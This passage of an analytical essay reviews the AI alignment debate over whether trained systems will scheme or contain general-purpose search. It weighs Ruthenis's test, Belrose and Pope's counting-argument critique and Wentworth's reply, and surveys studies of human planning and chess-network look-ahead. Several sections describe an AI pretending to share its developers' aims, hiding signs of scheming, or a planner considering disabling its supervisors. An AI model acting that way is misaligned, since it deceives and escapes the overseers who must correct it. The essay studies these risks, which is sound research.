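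The commenter answered that language models do impressive intellectual work, unlike puppies, and can still be steered without any apparent hidden drives. They judged this to be about 1.5 to 1 or 2 to 1 evidence that AI can greatly speed up science without dangerous goal-seeking. At 2 to 1, someone's confidence should rise from 50 to 67 percent. If five generations of more capable models were just as steerable, and each were independent evidence of the same strength, confidence would rise from 50 percent to 97 percent at 2 to 1, or to 88 percent at 1.5 to 1. The generations would probably be steerable for many of the same reasons, so the real figures should be lower. Still, this method lets people learn gradually from imperfect examples, and the commenter asked Ruthenis when he planned to start doing so.

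### Whether current models could refute Ruthenis

Ruthenis wrote that one could define the feared systems as those in the same class as humans. Read strictly, this definition would make his view impossible to refute, because any AI that couldn't plot would be excluded from the class for that reason. He needed a sign of general intelligence other than the ability to plot, and he chose original research.

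In Ruthenis's test, an AI is given a task, such as writing analytical software, that leads it to a mathematical problem nobody has solved. It has to recognise the problem instead of inventing an answer, develop the missing theory, and solve any further problems that come up. It should end up with working software and several layers of new concepts, each building on the one before. AIs would have to do this routinely, in most fields, without much special preparation. If they also resembled current models and kept those models' safety properties, Ruthenis said, that would be "significant evidence against my model".

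He also claimed that the algorithm for original research and the one for sophisticated scheming are literally the same. This gives four possible outcomes.

| | Can scheme | Can't scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Does original research | Fits his view | Counts against it |
| Doesn't do original research | Counts against it | Fits his view |

In 2023 Ruthenis placed language models in the bottom right. The mathematical results of 2026 have moved them towards the top row. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture "shook the mathematical world". This is much closer to original research than Ruthenis expected such models to come, though it isn't exactly the test he described, because the model didn't discover the problem while doing something else.

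Success at mathematics doesn't show whether a model can scheme. If a model does original research and nobody catches it scheming, it may be unable to scheme, or it may be good at hiding it. Ruthenis expects a scheming AGI to know that it shouldn't show any signs. A model that could do original research but couldn't scheme would refute him, but this inability is very hard to establish from behaviour alone. Researchers would need to find out how the model produces its results.

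His later statements make the test even less decisive. In a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis wrote that he was "more sure of LLMs [large language models] not scaling to AGI than ever", but he still gave about a 20 percent chance that they would scale to a transformative technology, runaway technological progress or human extinction. He has also argued that they could automate formal mathematics without being generally intelligent, because they can draw on far more known results than any person and consider more of them at once.

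In 2023 he had believed that the same limit kept language models both safe and unoriginal. If they could transform the world or kill everyone without general intelligence, their lack of it would no longer mean they are safe. The inversion might still be correct, but it would matter much less.

### Goal realism and the counting argument

AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised the counting argument for scheming, rather than appeals to introspection, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). A scheming AI pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own. Belrose and Pope quoted a version of the argument from a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. According to this version, an AI that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any goal and still do well by pretending.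 There are therefore more possible schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can never learn anything general. Their example was four-digit addition, but single digits are simpler. There are 100 pairs of digits and 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18. If a network has learned 90 of the pairs, it could answer the remaining ten in 19^10 ways, or about 6 trillion, and only one of these is correct for all ten. If all of these were equally likely, the network would almost certainly get some of the pairs wrong. In practice, networks regularly learn to add numbers they haven't seen. Training favours some solutions over others, so counting the possible solutions doesn't show which one a network will find.

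Someone could answer that behaviour follows from goals, so counting goals makes sense even if counting behaviours doesn't. Belrose and Pope call this view goal realism. It suggests that a mind has a goal slot and separate machinery that pursues whatever the slot contains. They instead defend goal reductionism, the view that the AI has learned many context-dependent heuristics, and that people say it has a goal when this is a compact way to describe what it does.

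Their first reason is that goal slots, which let the same machinery serve any goal, are inefficient. The machinery has to store information that is useless for the present goal, and it can't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. Engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from reusable modules. This resembles the earlier objection that specialised chess heuristics beat general ones, and it has the same weakness, which is that generality is worth the inefficiency if a system has to handle enough different goals.

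Belrose and Pope's second reason is that an inner objective may not describe what a system does. A hospital might plan operations by asking a language model for N plans, estimating the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and choosing the plan with the lowest estimate. The inner objective is to avoid lawsuits, but what the hospital does also depends on which plans the model suggests. Belrose and Pope expected that a very large N would turn up plans that exploit flaws in the estimates, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate.

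Suppose the model produces a plan for endless cleaning once in 10,000 plans, and that this plan always gets the lowest estimate. With N = 10, the hospital will consider it about 0.1 percent of the time and will nearly always choose an ordinary operation. With N = 10,000, it will consider endless cleaning 63 percent of the time, and with N = 100,000 almost always. Raising N therefore changes the behaviour completely without changing the objective. Belrose and Pope doubted that even an enormous N would produce plans to blackmail the administrators, because the estimates come from ordinary medical records, which would not make blackmail look especially safe.

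The example shows that an inner objective can be a poor guide to behaviour, but not that it always is. A* is a counterexample, since changing its destination and the matching estimates reliably changes where the route ends. Unlike the hospital's system, it has an accurate map and a clear definition of success. Belrose and Pope acknowledged that real inner optimisers would be more complicated than their example, but expected them to behave similarly. That seems doubtful for a planner that predicts the consequences of its plans instead of checking whether the plans resemble safe ones.

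They also accused goal realists of "a trick of language", in which someone calls a score inside a system an objective and readers then imagine that the system wants something. Their argument touches on the human case because people know wanting from their own lives as something that persists, leads to new ideas and resists obstacles. A number that a program minimises needn't have any of these properties, so anyone who thinks it does has to show that separately.

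### Whether goals are just behaviour

Belrose and Pope argued that behaviour is more fundamental than goals because an agent's goal can't change without changing what it would do in some possible situation. This doesn't follow. A thermostat set to 20 degrees behaves differently from one set to 22 when the room is at 21, so a thermostat's setting also can't change without changing what it would do in some possible situation. Yet the setting is a real part of the device, and it causes the behaviour.

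Belrose and Pope had a better argument about what training needs to achieve. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. In a pond where nearly all such dots are flies, both aims would feed the frog equally well, so natural selection couldn't have favoured one over the other. Belrose and Pope replied that there is no exact inner aim for selection to get right. Evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and AI training likewise only has to produce good behaviour.

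This is reassuring only while situations stay familiar. If an experimenter flicks black pellets past the frog, what the frog responds to matters a great deal, whether or not anyone calls that its goal. Belrose and Pope listed behaviour in unfamiliar situations among the major questions their approach leaves open.

Steven Byrnes later defended a version of the counting argument by treating a mind as a short program. "The goal is" takes fewer characters than "The goal is helpfulness", but a program that leaves the goal blank and uses whatever happens to be in the computer's memory will almost certainly get a goal that nobody intended. At eight bits per letter, "helpfulness" takes 88 bits, and only one of the 2^88 possible settings spells the word. However, this program already has a goal slot, and Belrose and Pope deny that training will produce one. Byrnes said he was assuming powerful planning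 ability from the start, and he wasn't sure this was a good way to think about current language models.

### Wentworth's answer

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, John Wentworth agreed that the post refuted a common version of the counting argument. He thought a better version would rely on compression, as his 2022 argument for search did. A preference for compact solutions explains why networks learn to add, and he expected goal slots to appear for the same reason. He used "goal-slots" and "general-purpose search" interchangeably. But compression might favour a reusable planner without favouring a separate place to store its goal, so his argument would need a further step to show that goal slots would appear.

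He thought the overall point of the section on goal realism was probably mostly true of language models and "false of humans", though he found most of its arguments too confused to be much evidence about either. If he is right, people have a kind of inner goal that current language models lack, so he can't draw conclusions about these models from humans. He can use the human case only to show that such minds are possible, or to forecast AI with a different design. He did expect most of the risk to come from future architectures that differ in important ways.

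Belrose found the compression argument confused. She wanted a much more rigorous definition of search and a reason why search would be compact in the way network training favours. Wentworth admitted that nobody understood general-purpose search well enough to define its mechanism rigorously, or network training well enough to formalise the compression argument. He also doubted, with low confidence, that internal general-purpose search would be the compact solution in current architectures. But he argued that the lack of a rigorous definition doesn't make an idea wrong, because every science had to work with informal concepts before it had exact ones.

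In the meantime he kept his 2022 definition, which covers only what a system can do. To connect that definition to a mechanism, he argued that people solve large, unfamiliar problems by breaking them into smaller ones and applying their general problem-solving to each part. He called this an explicit search architecture.

Anyone can watch people break problems into parts, so this argument doesn't depend on introspection. But it assumes that the same general ability handles every part. A system can split problems into parts without containing a general planner. One example is a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move three discs, the player moves the top two out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the two back on top. Moving two discs is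 the same problem on a smaller scale, so the program can solve a stack of any height by applying the same steps to smaller and smaller stacks, and it may be unable to do anything else. Wentworth's case is stronger for people because they split many kinds of problem, but they could have learned a different way of splitting each kind.

Wentworth added that language models had some general-purpose search outside the network, because they could imitate a person thinking aloud, though in 2024 he thought this didn't work very well. It works much better now, which is evidence that a system can solve a wide range of problems by search even if no single pass through its network contains a planner. Developers could change the goal of such a system by changing the text, but they would need to check that the written reasoning controls what the system does.

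Belrose also argued that an internal search mechanism is almost always benign, and that an AI that grabs power in pursuit of its goals might not use one. Wentworth agreed with the second claim but doubted the first, at least for general-purpose search. A route-finder is harmless because it considers only routes, but a planner that can consider any action might consider disabling its supervisors. Whether it disables them depends on its goal and on how it judges the result.

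### What evidence each of them would accept

Belrose didn't think her position depended on behaviourism, the view that psychology should study behaviour without appealing to inner mental states, being right about people. She thought the case for it was much stronger for AI, because training algorithms directly make some actions more likely and others less likely. One of her examples was REINFORCE, whose basic update is

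Δθ = α(R − b)∇log π(a|s)

Here θ is the network's weights, α is the step size, R is the reward and b is a baseline, such as the average reward. The last term is the direction of weight change that makes action a more likely in situation s. With a baseline of 0.4, an action that earns 1 becomes more likely and one that earns 0 becomes less likely.

The update equation has no term for a goal, but the network it trains could still have one. The update tends to strengthen whatever produced the action, whether that was a reflex or a planner. To find out which it was, someone has to examine the network or test it in situations where the two would act differently.

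Even so, the four disagree about what would count as an answer.

| | Central claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruthenis | Original research and scheming use the same algorithm | An AI that routinely does original research but can't scheme, or a detailed theory of how one could |
| Turner | An analogy with humans needs a shared mechanism | A demonstration that AI training and human learning produce lasting goals in the same way |
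| Belrose | Networks avoid search or learn only benign kinds | A precise definition of search, and a reason why training would favour a dangerous kind |
| Wentworth | Humans have general-purpose search, and different future AI may too | Signs that people handle different kinds of problem with shared or separate machinery |

Ruthenis and Belrose more or less stated what would change their minds. Turner's condition follows from his test for analogies. Wentworth named no such observation, so his entry is inferred from his argument about splitting problems. A commenter suggested a similar test in a reply to Ruthenis, which was to scan people's brains while they worked on very different tasks and measure how alike the scans were. If one general algorithm handles all the tasks, the scans should be more alike than shard theorists would predict. Ruthenis thought something like this might work, though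 he wasn't sure how to set it up.

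## What behaviour, spoken reports and brain data show about human planning

Comparing brain scans from very different tasks, as the commenter suggested to Ruthenis, would test only one part of the claim that people have general-purpose search. The claim has four parts: people can take on unfamiliar goals, they break problems into parts, they ignore some constraints while they plan, and they use one mechanism for all of this. Psychologists have studied all four without relying on how their own planning feels. The first three hold up well, but the fourth is much harder to establish because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

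### The General Problem Solver

In the late 1950s Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, a program to imitate human problem-solving. They asked people to think aloud while working on exercises in symbolic logic, looked for recurring steps in the transcripts, and built those steps into the program.

Its main method was means-ends analysis, the difference-reducing strategy that Shakey's planning program also used. If something prevents an action that would bring the goal closer, removing that obstacle becomes a new goal. Someone who wants to move a wardrobe from the hall to the bedroom could use the method like this.

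| Goal | Difference | Action | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wardrobe in the bedroom | It is in the hall | Carry it upstairs | It is too wide for the stairs |
| Wardrobe narrow enough | It is fully assembled | Take it apart | No screwdriver to hand |
| Screwdriver to hand | It is in the garage | Fetch it | Nothing |

The person fetches the screwdriver, takes the wardrobe apart and carries the pieces upstairs. The one remaining difference is that the wardrobe is in pieces, so they put it back together.

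This method isn't specific to furniture, and the program could also work on logic and puzzles. But for each kind of problem, its programmers had to supply a list of which actions reduce which differences. The method also gets stuck when a solution requires a step backwards. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer must ferry a fox, a goose and some grain across a river, one at a time, and can't leave the goose alone with either of the others. At one point he has to bring the goose back across, which makes the situation less like the goal.

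Newell, Shaw and Simon's (1958) theory explicitly predicted that people use much the same mechanism for different tasks. They expected the program in a person's head for solving mathematical problems to resemble the one that person uses to choose a chess move. The General Problem Solver showed that a single program could handle several kinds of problem, which makes the prediction plausible but doesn't confirm it.

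According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell turned increasingly to the limitations and inflexibilities that kept these early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind, and worked on them for some thirty years. In the early 1970s, he and Simon urged researchers to ask where people get their search strategies and their ways of representing a problem.

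The psychologist John Anderson (1993) argued that problem-solving organises human thought and that means-ends analysis is its main form, but he believed that research on problem-solving had suffered from its separation from learning theory. A shard theorist could accept much of this. Past rewards might teach someone which actions reduce which differences between their current state and their goal, and the resulting list would contain most of what makes them good at solving problems.

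### When people think aloud

The transcripts behind the General Problem Solver were first-person reports, so their accuracy is open to question, as with any other introspective evidence. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) addresses this question with a theory of how people produce such reports. According to the theory, people who think aloud put into words whatever they are attending to in short-term memory. This changes their thinking only if the instructions make them report something they would not otherwise have attended to.

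This gives fairly definite conditions for trusting a report. The person should speak while working or very soon afterwards, and should say what is passing through their mind without explaining it. The method works best for thoughts that are already in words, because someone picturing a route has to translate the picture. It works badly for practised skills, which leave little trace in short-term memory. A shopper who mutters "six o'clock, then the freezer stuff" meets these conditions, but she would not if she explained why she started with the time.

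*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who spoke while making a decision produced more usable statements, and said more about the intermediate steps, than people who described the decision afterwards. Much of the first-person evidence in the alignment debate is retrospective, and some of it, including Wentworth's grocery trip, may not describe a particular occasion.

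Newell and Simon used content reports from the people in their experiments as evidence of which thoughts came in which order. They proposed a mechanism themselves, rather than asking those people how problem-solving works, and wrote it as a program. Anyone could then run the program on a new problem and check whether it took the same steps as a person. If it didn't, the theory was wrong, even if it had seemed natural to everyone involved.

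### Taking on an unfamiliar goal

Ruthenis imagined someone who had forgotten tic-tac-toe, learned the rules again and worked out how to win. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with more than 1,000 people. They invented 121 two-player games, almost all new to the participants. The games resembled tic-tac-toe but varied in board size, the number of pieces a player could place and how a player won. In some, the first player to complete a line lost.

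In one study, 238 people read the rules and looked at an empty board, then estimated, without playing, how likely each game was to end in a draw and how likely the first player was to win. Their average estimates agreed reasonably well with the results of perfect play in the 78 games for which the researchers could calculate those results (R² = 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement). In another study, 302 people played 40 of the games, plus tic-tac-toe, against each other, playing each game only once.

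Collins and colleagues compared these people with several computer models. Their model considers each possible move, looks only one step ahead, and favours moves that bring it closer to winning or get in its opponent's way. It judges whether a game is fair by simulating about six quick games between two such players. This model accounted for 81 percent of the variation in people's average estimates of how the games would turn out, about as much as any model could, given the noise in the data. A model that looked about five moves ahead accounted for 65 percent, and one that moved at random for 47 percent. The simple model also predicted people's moves best in 37 of the 41 games. It typically gave the move a person chose about 1.7 times as much probability as the deeper model did.

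So people do take on new goals quickly. The evidence is behavioural, and it is better than a list of one colleague's jobs because the researchers controlled what was new. It also fits part of Ruthenis's account, since the best model of people's judgments simulates playing the games. But a mind could do this with one-step lookahead and a few rules of thumb about lines and blocking, which is much less than the powerful planner in his argument. The games also belonged to a familiar genre, and Collins and colleagues say it is an open question how well their model's rules would extend to more complex games or entirely new kinds.

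In some of the games, completing a line loses, which reverses the goal but leaves most of the other rules unchanged. The simple model did comparatively badly on these games, and in at least one of them, people who were asked to predict the next move spread their guesses over more squares than the models did. If people could swap in a new goal and plan as well as before, the reversal shouldn't cause them much trouble. Their uncertainty could mean that they needed new rules of thumb, as a planner does when its old heuristics no longer apply, but it could also mean that these games are harder to predict.

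### Breaking a problem into parts

Splitting a problem into parts can greatly reduce the search it requires. If every place on a map leads to three new ones and the destination is six steps away, there are up to 3⁶ = 729 routes to consider. If the planner knows that a café is halfway there, two searches of three steps each cover at most 27 + 27 = 54 routes.

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, proposed that people choose subgoals to make this saving. In their model, each leg of a journey has the value

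value = −(steps in the route) − (time spent searching for it)

and the planner adds up the legs. Suppose that the direct route to the post office takes 6 steps but 20 units of searching, for a total of −26. Going by the café takes 8 steps and only 10 units of searching, for a total of −18, so the café is a good subgoal even though it is slightly out of the way. The best subgoals depend on how the planner searches. They don't help someone who wanders at random, because a random walk might reach the post office without ever passing the café.

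To test the model, the researchers chose 30 small maps at random from all 11,117 possible networks of eight connected places. Each person learned one map by making 30 longer trips on it, mixed with shorter ones. The researchers then asked which place the person would visit on the way from one location to another, and which they would set as a subgoal. They analysed answers from 806 people, after excluding those whose routes were too inefficient.

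People gave consistent answers, and the model fitted the places they chose better than two rival theories of how an ideal planner would divide up a map. People who more often said they would use no subgoal tended to take longer routes (r = 0.29). This is good evidence that people use subgoals and benefit from them.

The study by Correa and colleagues is weaker evidence that people can report their subgoals accurately. It looked at trips in which a person took one of several shortest routes. In 75.3 percent of these trips, the route passed through the subgoal the person later named. Because shortest routes often share places, a randomly chosen one would have done so 70.5 percent of the time. Agreement was therefore only about a sixth of the way from chance to perfect (4.8 of a possible 29.5 points). Some people may have changed their minds between the trip and the question, so not every mismatch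 is necessarily a mistaken report.

The best predictor of people's answers was betweenness centrality, a simple statistic that measures how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places. People may therefore have used an approximate rule, such as "go by the busy junction", instead of weighing search time against distance. That rule would work for any destination on the map, so it is the kind of heuristic Wentworth expects, which depends on the environment and not on the exact goal. A shard theorist would also expect people to learn such a rule from many successful trips. We cannot infer from the subgoals or their efficiency whether people would use the same mental process to divide up a logic problem or a week's work.

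### Planning with part of the problem missing

People can also save effort by leaving things out. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, later published in Nature, suggested that people plan in a simplified version of the world, which they choose to suit the task. Their theory gives each simplified version c the value

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

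where π_c is the best plan for the simplified version, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real world, and |c| is the number of details the simplified version includes. In the experiments the details were obstacles in a maze, and each step to the goal cost one point. Here is how the theory would treat two obstacles, using made-up numbers.

| Obstacle | Steps if the planner considers it | Steps if not | Value if considered | Value if not |
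|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the obvious route | 12 | 16 | −13 | −16 |
| In a far corner | 12 | 12 | −13 | −12 |

The planner should consider the first obstacle and ignore the second.

In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes with seven obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were more aware of the ones that, according to the theory, they should consider. Because awareness ratings are introspective, Ho and colleagues also tested memory. They showed 78 people pairs of obstacles, only one of which had been in the maze, and asked which one they had seen there. People were better at recognising the obstacles that mattered for planning, including some that were far from the route they took.

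They might have remembered those obstacles because of how the maze looked or because of what happened on the way through. To check this, the researchers showed the same patterns to 88 people who had no need to plan, and had another 80 follow a trail of breadcrumbs along someone else's route. The theory still helped to predict the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for both groups' results. In another version, the researchers hid the obstacles, and people had to move the mouse over them to see them. They spent more time looking at the obstacles the theory picked out.

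These maze experiments are the strongest support for the idea that people simplify problems by ignoring constraints, and most of that support doesn't depend on people's reports of their own thoughts. The behaviour doesn't quite match problem relaxation, though, because people seemed to act directly on their plan for the simplified maze instead of using it to guide a search of the full one. The published measures also track which obstacles people considered and for how long, so they don't show that anyone dealt with the tightest constraint first, as Wentworth's shopper supposedly did.

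The theory also doesn't explain how people know what to ignore. To find the best simplification, the researchers' program tried planning with every possible set of obstacles. A maze with seven obstacles has 2⁷ = 128 such sets. Ho and colleagues don't think people do this, and it would be pointless, since planning once with all seven obstacles is less work than planning 128 times. People must have a way to notice what matters that takes less work. If that ability is itself a large stock of learned heuristics, the planner that uses them could be quite simple, and most of the skill would be in the heuristics.

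### How far ahead people look

With practice, people plan further ahead. van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a two-player game where the goal is to get four in a row on a four-by-nine board. They built a model that scores positions by counting features such as three pieces in a line, then explores the most promising sequences of moves. Fitted to 40 people's games, it predicted about 41 percent of their moves exactly. In separate tests it also predicted, less precisely, how long people thought and where they looked.

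Another 30 people played over five sessions. The model estimated that they looked about one move further ahead in the last session than in the first. Their ratings rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. The players did not get better at judging which features mattered. Planning and attention showed the same trends in 1,000 people who played on their phones, but these players also got better at judging positions.

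The model's estimate of four to six moves contradicts what players informally told the researchers. The players may have misjudged how far ahead they planned, or the model may overestimate it. The model often keeps searching after it has settled on a move, while people stop more sensibly, and a version that stopped early gave lower estimates. Van Opheusden and colleagues also note that the later moves in a plan are probably vague, so a player who says she looked two moves ahead may be counting only the moves she had definitely decided on.

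Other research suggests that people adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people's first attempts at a set of puzzles with eight computer planners, which looked between one and eight steps ahead. At each level of difficulty, the planner that best matched people was the one that looked just far enough ahead to solve the puzzle.

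A general planner that economises on effort would behave like this. But people new to a game look only one step ahead, while people who have practised search deeper, which suggests that the planner depends on knowledge of the particular game. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that stronger players were better at remembering the features that the researchers' model uses to judge positions. They suggest that recognising these features quickly lets a player consider more positions in the same time. If so, learned patterns make deeper search possible, and the two are not really competing explanations of skill.

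Psychologists use a separate test, the two-step task, to tell whether a choice comes from planning or habit. In a simple version, a player chooses between two doors. The left door usually leads to a red room and the right door to a blue one, but about three times in ten they lead to the other room. Each room contains boxes that may hold money. Suppose a player chooses the left door, ends up in the blue room, and finds money there. If she acts from habit, she will choose the left door again because it was followed by a reward, but if she plans, she will choose the right door because it leads to the blue room more often.

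People's choices in the task show the influence of both planning and stored responses. This supports the view, shared by both camps, that people sometimes use one and sometimes the other. But *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* points out that the task requires thinking only two steps ahead, so a player can consider every possibility. The task can detect planning on this small scale, but not the ability to search efficiently through a large problem.

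### How accurately people report their choices

Adam Morris, who compared unreported mental processes to the unnoticed gorilla, has also measured how well people can describe how they choose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then said how much weight they had given each attribute and which method they had used to choose.

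The researchers worked out the real weights from the choices. If someone nearly always takes the bigger home, whatever else differs, size must carry a lot of weight. They also worked out whether each person had weighed everything up or had used shortcuts: relying on one attribute, treating all the relevant attributes as equally important, or noting which option was better on each attribute but not by how much. These could combine into six methods, so a random guess would be right about 17 percent of the time.

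To test whether people were just inferring their methods from their own behaviour, the researchers showed the same choices to observers and paid the observers for accuracy. The table gives the average correlation between the reported and real weights, where 1 is perfect.

| Choices | Choosers' reports | Observers' reports | Choosers who named the right method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same set for everyone | 0.80 | 0.63 | 35% |
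| Homes, different sets | 0.86 | Not tested | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.32 | 47% |

People knew well how much weight they gave each attribute, and knew it better than observers could infer it. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding these people lowered the correlations only slightly (to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52). The result surprised decision scientists. The 147 who made predictions had expected a correlation of 0.44 for the homes on average, and none had expected more than 0.80.

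People were much less accurate about their methods. If everyone who didn't know their method guessed at random, the figures of 35 and 47 percent would mean that only about 22 and 36 percent knew it. The decision scientists predicted this result for the homes almost exactly.

These findings count against dismissing all reports of mental processes. The weight someone gives to a home's size is part of the mechanism that produces their choice, and Nisbett and Wilson's review suggested that people often get such things wrong. But people's reports were most accurate about what mattered to them, and less reliable about how they had combined those considerations. Arguments for general-purpose search depend on reports about how people combine considerations when planning, which is more complicated than choosing between two homes.

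The experiment's design also favoured introspection. The researchers listed every attribute in a table, told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and gave them clear descriptions of the possible methods. A writer who introspects about planning has to come up with the description as well as recognise that it fits. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have used other private knowledge, such as memories of past decisions, although those with more experience of such choices were no more accurate.

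Accuracy varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and the researchers couldn't find out why. Scores on questionnaires about self-reflection and insight didn't predict accuracy, so people who are confident that they understand their own minds aren't especially likely to describe them accurately.

### Many tasks, the same brain regions

None of this shows that one mechanism handles games, maps, mazes and house-hunting. Each group of researchers built a model for its own task, and the models have different parts. Brain data seem better suited to testing this, since they can show whether very different tasks use the same brain regions.

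The multiple-demand network is a set of regions towards the front and top of the brain that become more active during many kinds of difficult task. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* reports that these tasks include tests of memory, of holding back a response and of switching attention, and links the network to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *Intra- and Inter-individual Variability of Executive Functions* reports that damage to these regions in particular makes people worse at tests of fluid intelligence.

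Studies of brain damage are more informative than scans, because a region may be active during a task without contributing to it. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* tested 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and 165 healthy people. Both groups took a standard test of finding the missing piece of an abstract pattern. Only patients with damage to the frontal lobes did worse than healthy people, and damage on the right had a larger effect than damage on the left.

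A shared network is the result Ruthenis's commenter would have hoped for. It is some evidence against the most extreme alternative, that each kind of task has completely separate machinery, but few people hold that view. Thomson's model of many small abilities also predicts that different tests will use overlapping brain regions.

Brain scans are too coarse to show whether two tasks that activate the same region use the same procedure. A typical scan divides the brain into cubes a few millimetres wide, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. Two tasks could use different neurons in the same cube, and the scan would show the same region active for both. Even the same neurons could run different procedures, just as one computer processor can run both a chess program and a spreadsheet.

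The network may also do something that planning requires but that isn't itself planning. When people follow a set of new rules, those with lower fluid intelligence make more errors as the number of rules grows. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation* adds that errors can increase even when people know that the extra rules don't currently apply. It suggests that they have trouble focusing on the relevant part of a complicated set of instructions. Focusing in this way resembles ignoring irrelevant obstacles in a maze. Both a planner and a collection of shards would benefit from this ability.

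Some patients also have trouble with everyday planning for reasons that the network doesn't seem to explain. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess reported on patients who did well on standard tests but could not organise a series of errands in a shopping street. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) describes later research in which loss of fluid intelligence explained patients' difficulties with several standard tests but not with a more lifelike task. If a single mechanism did all of a person's planning, damage that left them unable to organise errands should also have impaired their performance on the tests. However, errands require more than planning, and a patient might plan them well but then forget to carry out the plan.

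*Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* tries to separate such explanations by having patients play the four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues used. The patients had damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes, outside the main regions of the multiple-demand network. A patient could play worse because she searches less deeply, misses pieces on the board or misjudges positions, and a model fitted to her moves can help tell these causes apart. The distinction matters because only shallower search would be damage to the search itself.

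To show that people have a goal slot, an experimenter would need to change only the brain activity that represents the goal and then see the person plan just as competently for the new one. Finding a region whose activity differs between someone planning a holiday and someone planning a funeral wouldn't be enough, since those plans also involve different memories, feelings and people. Nobody can do that experiment on a person with current methods, but researchers can attempt it in an artificial network.

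## What experiments on trained networks show about search and retargeting

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network (the numbers its units pass on while it processes an input), change any of them, and run the network again. This lets them investigate four questions that arguments about search often run together:

- Does the network look ahead, so that the consequences of later steps affect the present one?
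- Does it use one search process for different kinds of problem?
- Can someone change its goal while leaving its competence intact?
- Does it pursue one consistent goal?

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't imply answering yes to the others. A chess program can look many moves ahead without being able to plan a shopping trip, and a thermostat keeps to one goal without looking ahead.

### Reading activations and changing them

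A probe is a small formula that predicts a variable from a network's activations. Researchers build one by recording the activations in many situations, along with what they want to predict (such as whether the agent later turned left or right), and fitting a set of weights for each possible answer. In a new situation, the probe calculates a total for each answer by multiplying each activation by that answer's weight for it and adding the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total. For example, if two activations are 1 and 2, and the weights are 2 and 0 for "left" and 0 and 1.5 for "right", the totals are 2 for left and 3 for right, so the probe predicts "right".

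A probe can also pick up information the network never uses. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the model's later outputs, but producing them takes no planning. *Searching for Search* describes a similar risk with chess. A probe that seems to detect the king's safety might be responding to the number of pieces on the board, because the two are correlated.

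Interventions deal with this problem by changing the activations and observing what the network does. In the example, adding the weights for "left" to the activations changes them to 3 and 2, and the totals to 6 for left and 3 for right. If the agent now turns left, the activations influence its choice. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies both standards to rhyming. If a probe can read the coming rhyme much better at one place in the network than elsewhere, that place counts as merely compatible with planning. It counts as an active planning site if swapping in activations from a different rhyme redirects the output.

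Interventions can mislead too. Activations often serve several purposes, so an edit may damage more than the researcher intended. And if researchers find no plan, the network may still have stored one in a form that their method can't detect.

### Looking ahead in chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only the network, which proposes a move after a single pass through its 15 layers. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, because simple rules of thumb were unlikely to solve such puzzles.

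In many of these puzzles, the player sacrifices a piece, the opponent captures it, and the player then makes a decisive move. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test whether the decisive move affected the choice of the sacrifice. They made a small change to the board that altered the best move and ran the network on the result. They then copied the activations for one square into a run on the original board, a technique called activation patching.

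When they did this in layer 10 for the square where the decisive move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. Leaving aside the changed square and the landing square of the first move, the most influential of the other squares had an average effect of 0.55, which would take 50 percent to about 37 percent. So information about a later move strongly affected the choice of the current one. A probe could also identify the later move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on a network with random weights.

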